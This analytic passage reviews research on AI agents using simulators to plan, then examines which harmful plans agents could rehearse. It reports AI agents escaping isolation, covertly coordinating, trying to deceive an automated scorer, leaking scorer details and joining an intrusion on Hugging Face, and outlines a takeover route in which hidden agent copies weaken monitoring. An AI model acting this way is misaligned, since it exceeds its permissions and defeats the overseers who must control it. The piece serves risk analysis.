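On each turn, the agent chooses an action and whether to run it in the real environment or the simulator. The simulator runs the action on a copy of the environment and returns the result, leaving the real environment unchanged. Results from both go into one history, which the agent reads before its next turn. An episode ends when the agent reaches its goal or has used 15 turns.

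Four of the eight tasks required actions: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding an object in a 3D house, moving blocks with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. The other four were sets of multiple-choice questions about where things are in images. For these questions, the simulator was Wan2.1, a video generator that showed how a scene might look after a change.

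Nine models attempted the tasks in three modes. In the first, the model was not told that a simulator existed. In the second, it could use the simulator but did not have to. In the third, its instructions required it to simulate before acting. The table shows the average success rate on the four action tasks and how often each model simulated at least once when simulation was optional.

| Model | Unavailable | Optional | Forced | Episodes with simulation (optional mode) |
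|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 66% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 7% |

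Access to a simulator that predicted outcomes perfectly made most of the nine models perform worse. The average across all nine fell from 37 per cent without the simulator to 33 per cent when using it was optional and 22 per cent when it was compulsory.

GPT-5's gain of one point is too small to be meaningful. On the image questions, GPT-5 never called the optional simulator, yet in one of the four sets its answers changed from wrong to right on 6.9 per cent of questions and from right to wrong on 6.5 per cent. Only chance or the longer prompt can explain those changes. Llama-4-Maverick's loss of eight points is harder to explain this way, because the model simulated in almost every episode.

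GPT-5 did better on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.89 with the optional simulator and 0.91 with the compulsory one. In Sokoban, a wrong push can leave a box permanently stuck against a wall, so trying moves in a simulator first is obviously useful. GPT-5 simulated in only 14 per cent of those puzzles and solved 14 per cent.

In the forced mode, each simulation used up one of the 15 turns. GPT-4o-mini made about 12 simulator calls in episodes that lasted about 14 turns, which left it roughly two turns for real moves. Its success rate of 0.04 may be due more to running out of turns than to misusing foresight. GPT-5 had about seven turns left for real moves and still lost nine points, but the experiment can't separate the two causes for any model.

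Requiring simulation worked much better in SIMPACT, the robot-arm system described earlier, where the model received the results of ten simulated sequences together and simulating did not use up any moves. The agents in the forced mode had to simulate before each action, but they did not have to compare alternatives.

### Asking, reading and stopping

To find out why simulation helped or hurt, Qian and colleagues sorted 60 cases by hand and had GPT-4o label the rest. GPT-4o's main explanation matched theirs in 82 per cent of the 60 hand-sorted cases. They group the failures into three stages.

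The first is deciding what to simulate. Agents tended to settle on one guess and use the simulator to confirm it. For example, if the water agent has already decided to reverse the old pipe, it might simulate the reversal, see water arrive at the hospital and go ahead without simulating any other route. The instructions may have encouraged this habit, because they told the agents to use the simulator to verify hypotheses, and the worked example for each action task simulated a single sequence of moves.

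Agents then had trouble interpreting the results. Vague requests to the video generator produced ambiguous pictures, which left the model more confused than before. The exact copies avoided this ambiguity, but agents often discounted what they saw and grew more confident in their original belief. The instructions may again be partly responsible, because they described the simulator as "predictive, not authoritative", which is sensible advice for most simulators but bad advice when the simulator is exact.

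The most common problems in the action tasks came at the third stage, turning the result into progress. Agents repeatedly simulated and replanned without moving towards the goal. Episodes with more simulator calls had lower success rates, but this doesn't prove that the calls caused the failures, since an agent probably simulates more when a puzzle is hard.

For these nine models, the results count against the proposed answer. Premise 4 was false for them because they had a perfect external world model, yet having one didn't help. But all nine are now old, and none is close to GPT-6 Astra, which wrote simulators for itself when it had a sandbox.

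### When a simulation is worth its cost

A simulation is wasted if the agent would have chosen correctly without it, and harmful if it leads the agent to abandon a correct choice. In *When and How Much to Imagine*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often each happens. Their agent answered questions about photographs, such as what someone would see after turning left, with the help of a program that draws the scene from new viewpoints.

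Without the program, the model answered 62.0 per cent of the questions correctly. When it used the program on every question, it scored 66.6 per cent and took about 30 times as long. If it had used the program only where it led to a correct answer, it would have scored 75.3 per cent. Simulating every time therefore corrected about 13 answers in every hundred and spoiled about 9. An agent that could predict which questions simulation would help with would gain almost three times as much as one that always simulated. Extra views didn't reliably raise the score, and too many lowered it.

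Yu and colleagues then trained a small model to make that choice. For each question it either skips the simulation or plans up to six camera movements, and a second model answers the question. The small model's reward is

reward = 1 if the answer is right − 0.1 × (number of movements) − 0.5 if it skipped and the answer is wrong

with a further penalty for output that the software can't read. Suppose the chance of a right answer is 60 per cent without simulation and 70 per cent with two movements. Skipping earns 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 on average, and simulating earns 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the model should simulate. If the chances are 90 and 95 per cent, skipping earns 0.85 and simulating 0.75. Without the penalty for a wrong skip, a model in doubt would learn to skip, because a wrong answer after a simulation costs something and a wrong answer without one would cost nothing.

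Training the small model that decides when to simulate raised the answering model's score from 61.3 to 69.3 per cent, while simulator calls rose from about 1.8 to about three per question. Before training, the small model had been simulating too little or asking for the wrong views. The answering model scored 59.3 per cent alone and 66.7 per cent with an earlier method that called the simulator about 12 times per question.

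### Training the habit

Rewarding an agent for useful simulation is difficult because an untrained agent rarely produces any. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Imagination*, tried several reward schemes on similar spatial questions. When they rewarded the model only for doing better with the simulator than without it, the model almost stopped simulating, using the simulator on 4.9 per cent of questions. When they instead gave a small bonus for using the simulator, at most once per question, the model used it on 98.1 per cent.

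To solve this, they trained the model in two phases. The first gave the bonus, so that the model learned to make valid requests. The second kept the bonus and also compared each answer with one the model gave when it was forbidden to simulate, rewarding better answers and penalising worse ones. The resulting model simulated on 61.5 per cent of questions and had the best score, 38.8 per cent. The two simpler schemes scored 34.3 and 36.1 per cent, and the model scored 29.8 per cent before training.

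Only part of that improvement came from the simulator. On questions about relative position, the original model scored 30.8 per cent without simulation. The trained model scored 36.4 per cent when it could not simulate, 40.1 when it had to, and 42.3 when it could choose. Training therefore also improved the model's unaided answers, which accounts for about half of the total gain. Compulsory simulation helped most on questions about the camera's position relative to an object, raising the score from 39.2 to 56.8 per cent, but it lowered the score on questions about the positions of two objects relative to each other.

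The same study comes closest to repeating the forced mode with a newer model. Gemini 3 Flash, with no special training, improved from about 45 to 49.5 per cent when it had to use the simulator, but gained almost nothing when a general-purpose image generator replaced it. The older and smaller Qwen3-VL-8B got slightly worse with the same simulator on that benchmark and much worse on another, where it fell from 36.8 to 27.6 per cent. Apparently, a capable enough model can benefit even from forced simulation if the simulator is good.

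Agents that simulate in words can also learn when to do it. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to decide on each turn whether to make a new plan, continue the old one or simply act. The plans consist of proposed actions and predicted states, so the language model also serves as the world model. Further training made the plans 22.8 per cent longer on average but raised the share of turns with planning by only two percentage points. The agent still planned too much on some simple tasks.

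These experiments all reward the agent for correct answers to questions it can attempt thousands of times, so it can learn when drawing a picture is worthwhile. It is unknown whether this habit carries over to decisions like reversing a water main, where training can't include the failures.

### Plans that run and fail later

The agents in the action tasks found out when a move went wrong, but a cooking plan can fail without any sign. For example, a cook who slices raw chicken and then chops salad on the same board can complete every step without noticing that the salad is contaminated.

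*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) simulates a kitchen to detect mistakes like this. The simulator has 77 actions and 262 objects, and it tracks contamination as it spreads from hands to boards to food. An immediate failure is a step that can't be carried out, such as picking up an egg with full hands. A latent failure lets the plan continue, and the simulator finds it by checking the whole kitchen at the end. Some latent failures can be fixed later, such as leaving salt out of a soup, but others are irreversible, such as contaminating a salad with bacteria.

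Six language models each wrote plans for 100 dishes, with about 27 actions per dish. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote 17 plans without errors. GPT-5.4 wrote 13 error-free plans, and 56 of its plans contained a latent failure, the most of any model. About half of GPT-5.4's latent failures were irreversible, compared with nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's.

Lu and colleagues then changed the prompt so that, before each step, the model had to predict what the step would do and revise the step if the predicted result looked bad. This method, which they call counterfactual foresight, uses no external simulator.

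| Result for 100 dishes | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with foresight | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans without any error | 13 | 54 | 11 | 52 |
| Plans with a latent failure | 56 | 17 | 29 | 20 |
| Plans with an irreversible failure | 24 | 14 | 28 | 16 |
| Latent failures per plan | 1.11 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |

GPT-5.4's first plan for one dish called for handling raw bacon and then picking up bread with unwashed hands, and it left the stove on at the end. With foresight, the model's plan dealt with the bread and cheese before the bacon and turned the stove off before serving. The two weakest models gained very little from foresight, and almost all of their plans contained errors with or without it.

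The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of foresight, because the foresight runs also used more reasoning (GPT-5.4 went from low effort to high) and a prompt that named typical hazards, including the shared cutting board. Lu and colleagues also tested the parts of the prompt separately. Asking GPT-5.4 only to track the state cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures at 1.13, while asking it only to check for hazards halved the latent failures. Predicting the next state seems to do little to prevent latent failures unless the planner is told which hazards to look for. They also tried a second read-through with a checklist, which left slightly fewer plans with latent failures than foresight did for both models in the table, but more errors overall.

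When GPT-5.4 could carry out each step in the simulated kitchen and see the result before choosing the next, its immediate failures fell to just 0.06 per plan, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The feedback showed nothing unusual when contamination happened, and the extra steps created more chances for it. An agent that relies on trial and error will therefore handle immediately visible obstacles well but do badly with damage that shows up late.

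This is also evidence about premise 3. The models evidently had the information that raw meat contaminates a board, since a prompt was enough to bring it into many of their plans, but they did not reliably apply it at the right moment without one. That failure is easier to fix than an inability to predict, at least in a kitchen, where somebody can write down the hazards beforehand. Even with the prompt, 14 of GPT-5.4's 100 plans contained an irreversible mistake.

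### Comparing rival plans

Qian and colleagues recommend that agents use simulation to choose between several hypotheses instead of confirming one. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on office and app software that the agent could not copy. A simulating agent predicts an action's result by querying the live system with read-only commands and running code on what it finds. The main agent uses these predictions to write several complete plans, then carries out one. On the easiest tasks in the AppWorld benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 57 per cent of the time with one candidate plan, 75 per cent with four and 91 per cent with sixteen. An older method, which predicted results from a fixed summary of the system, reached 38 per cent with sixteen.

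An agent needs far fewer lookups when it uses each result to choose the next one. If each of three records points to one of ten possible next records, an agent that reads them in order needs at most four lookups. The paper proves that an agent that must choose all its lookups in advance may need about 900 to be right 90% of the time.

The water agent could apply these findings to the burst main, which will take 25 hours to repair. The district's tank holds 600 cubic metres and loses 50 an hour, so the hospital would run out of water after 12 hours if the agent did nothing.

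1. **Name the rival plans.** The agent can reverse the old pipe, which costs almost nothing, or hire road tankers for $40,000. Either would bring in 30 cubic metres an hour.
2. **Say what result would separate them.** Opening the valve will send a surge of pressure down the pipe. The agent decides beforehand that if the simulated surge exceeds what a badly corroded pipe could stand, it will hire the tankers. Fixing the threshold first makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.
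3. **Simulate each plan to the end.** With either supply, the tank lasts 30 hours. The agent also checks the final state for anything left undone, such as a valve still open after the repair.
4. **Weigh the irreversible mistake.** Suppose the pipe has a 5 per cent chance of splitting, as estimated earlier, and a split would cost $1 million. Suppose also that the simulation gives a warning for 90 per cent of pipes that would split and 20 per cent of those that wouldn't.
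5. **Stop.** Once the result falls on one side of the threshold, the agent acts on it, unless another simulation could realistically change the decision.

Without a simulation, reversing the pipe has an expected loss of $50,000, so the agent should hire the tankers. Of 1,000 such pipes, 50 would split if reversed. The simulation would give a clean result for five of those 50 and for 760 of the 950 sound pipes. After a clean result, the chance of a split is 5 in 765, or 0.65 per cent, and the expected loss from reversing the pipe is about $6,500. After a warning, the chance is 19 per cent and the expected loss is about $191,000. If the agent reverses the pipe after a clean result and hires tankers after a warning, its average cost is about $14,400, which is $25,600 less than if it always hired tankers.

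The simulation would save nothing if a split cost $10 million. The expected loss from using the pipe would be about $65,000 even after a clean result, so the agent should hire the tankers either way. The simulation would also save nothing if a split cost $100,000, because the pipe would be the better choice even after a warning. With these error rates, the simulation can change the decision only if a split would cost between about $210,000 and $6.1 million. For the most serious mistakes, an agent needs a much more reliable simulator or a safer alternative, and rerunning a mediocre simulator provides neither.

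Time also limits how many simulations the agent can run. The tank keeps draining at the full rate while the agent thinks, and it won't last until the repair unless the agent starts one of the two plans within 3 hours and 20 minutes. If a surge simulation takes an hour, the agent can run three before then.

The 90 per cent figure is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody has tested the simulator on water running backwards through this pipe. But the agent doesn't need to know it exactly. If a split costs $1 million and the other figures stay the same, reversing the flow after a clean result is cheaper as long as the simulation catches more than about 37 per cent of the pipes that would split.

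## Which high-stakes plans can be rehearsed in advance

The water agent could at least simulate the surge before opening the valve, because engineers understand pressure in pipes. An agent with a harmful plan would have to do the same five jobs, from choosing what to model to acting on the result, and how well it could do them depends on the kind of harm.

### Four kinds of plan

| Kind of plan | Does a faithful simulator exist? | Can the agent check it? | Can it try the plan in small, reversible steps? |
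|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into software | For the software, yes; for the network around it, partly; for the defenders, no | Yes, wherever it can run a copy | Often, until somebody notices |
| Misusing a physical or biological process | For some engineered systems, but not for a whole body or population | Only with measurements or experiments | Parts of it, slowly, and some damage is permanent |
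| Influencing people and institutions | No | Partly, with trials on real people | Often with the public, rarely with a single decision-maker |
| Seizing lasting control | No | No | Only the early stages |

Breaking into software is the easiest of these to rehearse. Anyone can run an exact copy of a public program, and security teams practise on ranges, which are networks built for mock attacks. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, a paper from September 2026, describes two such exercises that agents attempted. Experts had divided one into nine subtasks and the other into ten. An agent with a range could therefore practise a whole sequence of steps, not just each step separately.

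Supplying the inputs is harder because an outsider doesn't know exactly which software versions a company runs, how it has configured them or who is watching. The practice network may therefore differ from the real one in a way that matters. The surest way to find out is to look inside the real network, which requires starting the intrusion.

Physical systems vary in how well an attack on them can be rehearsed. EPANET calculates pressures in a water network as accurately for an attacker who wants to cut off a hospital as for the water company, but the attacker is less likely to know the condition of the pipes. Biological simulators are much weaker. None reliably predicts what a new substance will do in a whole body, so a hostile agent would have to experiment. Experiments are slow and require equipment, materials and probably human helpers, who might report the agent. Small experiments also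 reveal little about effects across a population, where people change their behaviour as events unfold.

The weak point in rehearsing attempts to influence people is checking the simulation. Simulated people can give realistic answers and still respond to a message differently from real people, so an agent would have to test its messages on real people. It could often do this the way advertisers do, by showing two versions to small groups and keeping the better one. This could work for propaganda, where one failed message would do the agent little harm. It would not work for a particular minister or company board, because a clumsy first approach might put them on guard permanently.

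A lasting seizure of control means taking power over a company, a state or more, and keeping it against people who want it back. Cotra (2026) sketches one route in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Agents first set up a hidden deployment of copies that run inside an AI company without permission. They weaken the monitoring and recruit newer models. Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controls the company's development of future systems. Governments and armed forces may by then depend on those systems, so the group could take power by force.

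In August 2026, Cotra expected that leading agents would probably be able to manage the first stage within six months. Agents could rehearse much of that stage because it is a software intrusion. The later stages depend on the decisions of executives, rival companies and governments. No simulator reproduces those decisions faithfully, and there is no record of similar events to check one against. The agents also couldn't safely try those stages on a small scale, because discovery would change how people treated every AI system afterwards.

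### Planning without a simulator

A harmful plan may not need a simulator, since people have seized governments with no better guide than their own judgement. An agent can copy a method that worked before, or combine familiar steps in a new order. If it combines steps, the whole plan may have no precedent, but the agent only has to predict how the steps will fit together. It can also try something and see what happens.

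Trial and error works well when failures do little harm. Suppose a plan has five stages, and each attempt at a stage has a 20 per cent chance of success. If every stage has to work first time, the plan has a 0.03 per cent chance of success (0.2⁵). If the agent can retry each stage without limit, it eventually succeeds, after a total of 25 attempts on average.

Most plans fall somewhere in between. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the whole plan, perhaps because somebody notices. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting through one stage is

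p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

and the chance of getting through all five is that number to the fifth power. The table compares an agent that succeeds on 20 per cent of its attempts with one whose simulator has raised this to 60 per cent.

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the plan | Plan succeeds, p = 20% | Plan succeeds, p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 97% |
| 10% | 19% | 72% |
| 100% | 0.03% | 8% |

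The agent can manage without the simulator when failures are rarely fatal. If every failure is fatal, using the simulator makes success about 240 times as likely, but the plan still fails more than 90% of the time.

People who respond to the plan increase d as the plan proceeds. A failed attempt teaches both the attacker and the defenders, who may fix the weakness or start watching for the next attempt. Copying known methods has a similar drawback, because defenders have prepared for the best-known ones.

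Feedback can also arrive too late. In the simulated kitchen, seeing the result of each step almost eliminated GPT-5.4's immediate failures but left it with more hidden ones. An intruder whose commands all work but leave traces in a log has made the same kind of mistake, and may not find out for days.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how far agents can get by trial and error. In the most detailed study of the agents' reasoning, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the study.

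OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some discovered that they could leave messages in a shared service for installing software, and about 1,200 ended up using it. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they thought that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

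The scorer made no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the calculated flag. The agents had got the idea of a stricter scorer from the ExploitGym paper, and hundreds of them spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist. They had failed to check their model, which is one of the five jobs.

The agents were much better at experimenting. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so no agent could watch its own answer being scored. Before finishing, some agents left scripts that would send information to the message board once scoring began. After many failures, one script revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. In a different experiment, an agent volunteered to try to reset its machine, although this might end its run. It never reported back, and the others warned against repeating the test.

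These experiments bear on the objection because an action that would be irreversible for one agent became a trial the group could easily recover from. In the notation above, d can be 100 per cent for each agent and close to zero for a group of a thousand. This works only if each agent has its own copy of whatever might break, whereas a thousand water agents would still have only one old pipe to test.

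There is no known evidence that the agents rehearsed the whole attack on Hugging Face, and much of it followed a familiar pattern. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face summary that counts about 17,600 recovered actions. The company wrote that the attackers followed "a standard escalation shape" once they had a foothold. OpenAI found that the main model involved had been rewarded in training for probing its surroundings when the intended tools didn't work, and for using improvised channels to contact other agents. Its first moves may therefore have been learned habits rather than planned steps. The agents also found previously unknown flaws, but an agent can often test a suspected software flaw immediately, without predicting the result.

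*Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, analyses 510 files that the attackers left in public storage in less than nine hours. Most of their attempts failed, but enough succeeded. They wrote code for the same login process at least three times, and guessed file names one by one when a directory listing would have shown them all. HiddenLayer saw "no coherent strategy", but the transcripts suggest that some of the repetition happened simply because hundreds of agents were working in parallel.

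Agents showed some foresight on a small scale. Wijk and colleagues report that agents apparently began backing up their notes on the message board so the notes would survive a machine reset. They also describe an agent that considered adding an untested trick to its submission, but dropped the idea after estimating that the trick would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might do damage in more than 20 per cent.

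The incident shows that language-model agents can coordinate a harmful action across several organisations' systems, over several days, with no known rehearsal. The leaky sandboxes that LeCun blamed don't explain how hundreds of agents divided up the work afterwards.

It is much weaker evidence about long-term strategy. The agents "often lacked a clear story" for how the attack would help them, and many hoped only to find something interesting. When they tried to avoid detection, they mostly dealt with whatever automatic check was blocking the next step and rarely considered the people who might investigate. When Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, one agent seems to have concluded that the server was overloaded and decided to wait.

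The agents may still have been capable of strategy. They were trying to fool a scorer, and Cotra thinks they could easily have planned further ahead if they had been trying to fool human investigators. The most important coordinators all stopped running early on 12 July, possibly because something outside their control shut them down, so nobody knows what they would have done next.

The evidence also has gaps. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. They warn that it made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. Their study stops at 13 July. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The later agents could continue the earlier agents' work even if none of the earlier agents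 had planned for that.

### Weak planners with strong tools

Some people who write about AI risk expect the first dangerous agents to plan badly. They argue that language-model agents are especially weak at medium-term planning and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. An agent might therefore become good enough at hacking or persuasion to do serious harm while good plans still took it a lot of effort and it seldom made them. It might act too early, or take actions that didn't serve its goal.

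The Hugging Face agents fit this description fairly well, since they were skilled at breaking in but poor at considering whether they needed to. If the pattern holds, people may see clumsy attempts before competent ones. But clumsy ones can still do a lot of damage, and Cotra thinks there may not be another warning as clear as this one.

An agent can also make up for poor planning by pursuing many plans at once. If it pursued 100 independent plans, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 63 per cent of the time. The plans probably wouldn't be independent, though, because the first failures would alert the people the other plans depended on. Running plans in parallel works better when failures stay hidden or when the targets don't talk to one another.

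The opposing argument is that planning ability is building up outside agents, in forecasting systems, simulators and automated wargames. These tools seem harmless because they have no goals of their own, and companies have good reasons to improve them. Once a capable agent has a goal, it can use all of them. Some call this a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates before anyone has the software to exploit it, so progress is sudden when the software arrives.

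A tool that plans as well as a person adds little to what people can already do, but it could greatly improve an agent that plans badly. Bringing planning tools up to human level would therefore help agents more than the people trying to control them. One response is to restrict agents and keep developing the tools. Another, based on the expectation that people will build agents anyway, is to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that influential agents arrive while the tools are still poor. That seems a dangerous way to get warning of the risks, since it would put more agents into use before anyone knew how to control them.

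Some of this overhang already exists. AI forecasters now do about as well as professionals, and GenWar lets a language model give orders in a combat simulator. But models with access to a simulator can't always use it well. Most of the nine older models did worse with a perfect simulator than without one. This limitation offers protection that may not last long, since training has already taught small models when a simulation is worth running, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its own simulators when it had an environment to run them in.

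The overhang should matter most where the tools are accurate, as they are for software. An agent trying to predict a government's reaction would get much less help from tools, because people don't have a reliable simulator for that.

### A simulation that contains the agent

A simulator for the burst main can leave out the water agent, because the pressure in the pipe is the same whoever opens the valve. The result of an attempt to take control of a country depends on what the agent does later, what its copies do, and how everyone reacts once they suspect something, so a simulator for that plan has to include the agent.

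Fully simulating a group whose members are also predicting the group quickly becomes impossible. Suppose each of 700 agents tries to predict the group by simulating all 700 members. If the simulated agents do the same, each real agent needs 490,000 further simulations, and one more level adds 343 million. At some level the agent has to stop simulating and use a summary, such as "nine in ten will join".

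A rough summary is sometimes good enough. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents as established on the message board before the Hugging Face attack, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in, so a rough summary would have predicted the turnout well. It would not have predicted that one agent would find that another had changed shared files despite its request to leave them alone, or that one would accidentally impersonate another and set off an unintended action. The agents could surprise one another even though they ran the same model or closely related ones.

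A prediction can also change what it predicts. Suppose the water company publishes a forecast that a share x of households will fill their bathtubs, and this alarms people so that the share who do is 0.1 + 0.5x. If the company forecasts 10 per cent, 15 per cent of households fill their bathtubs, but if it forecasts 20 per cent, exactly 20 per cent do. As long as the actual share changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will be accurate once published.

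To find that forecast, the company has to know how households respond, which here means the values 0.1 and 0.5. It could estimate them from earlier shortages. An agent planning to take over a country would need to know how governments, armies and rival AI systems would respond, but there are no earlier AI takeovers to estimate this from.

Opponents can also make themselves hard to predict on purpose. If a defender can work out which of two doors the agent plans to use, and always guards that one, any plan that commits to one door fails. The agent could choose at random, but no simulator could then remove the chance of failure. It could test the defences first, but a defender who noticed the test would change how both doors were guarded.
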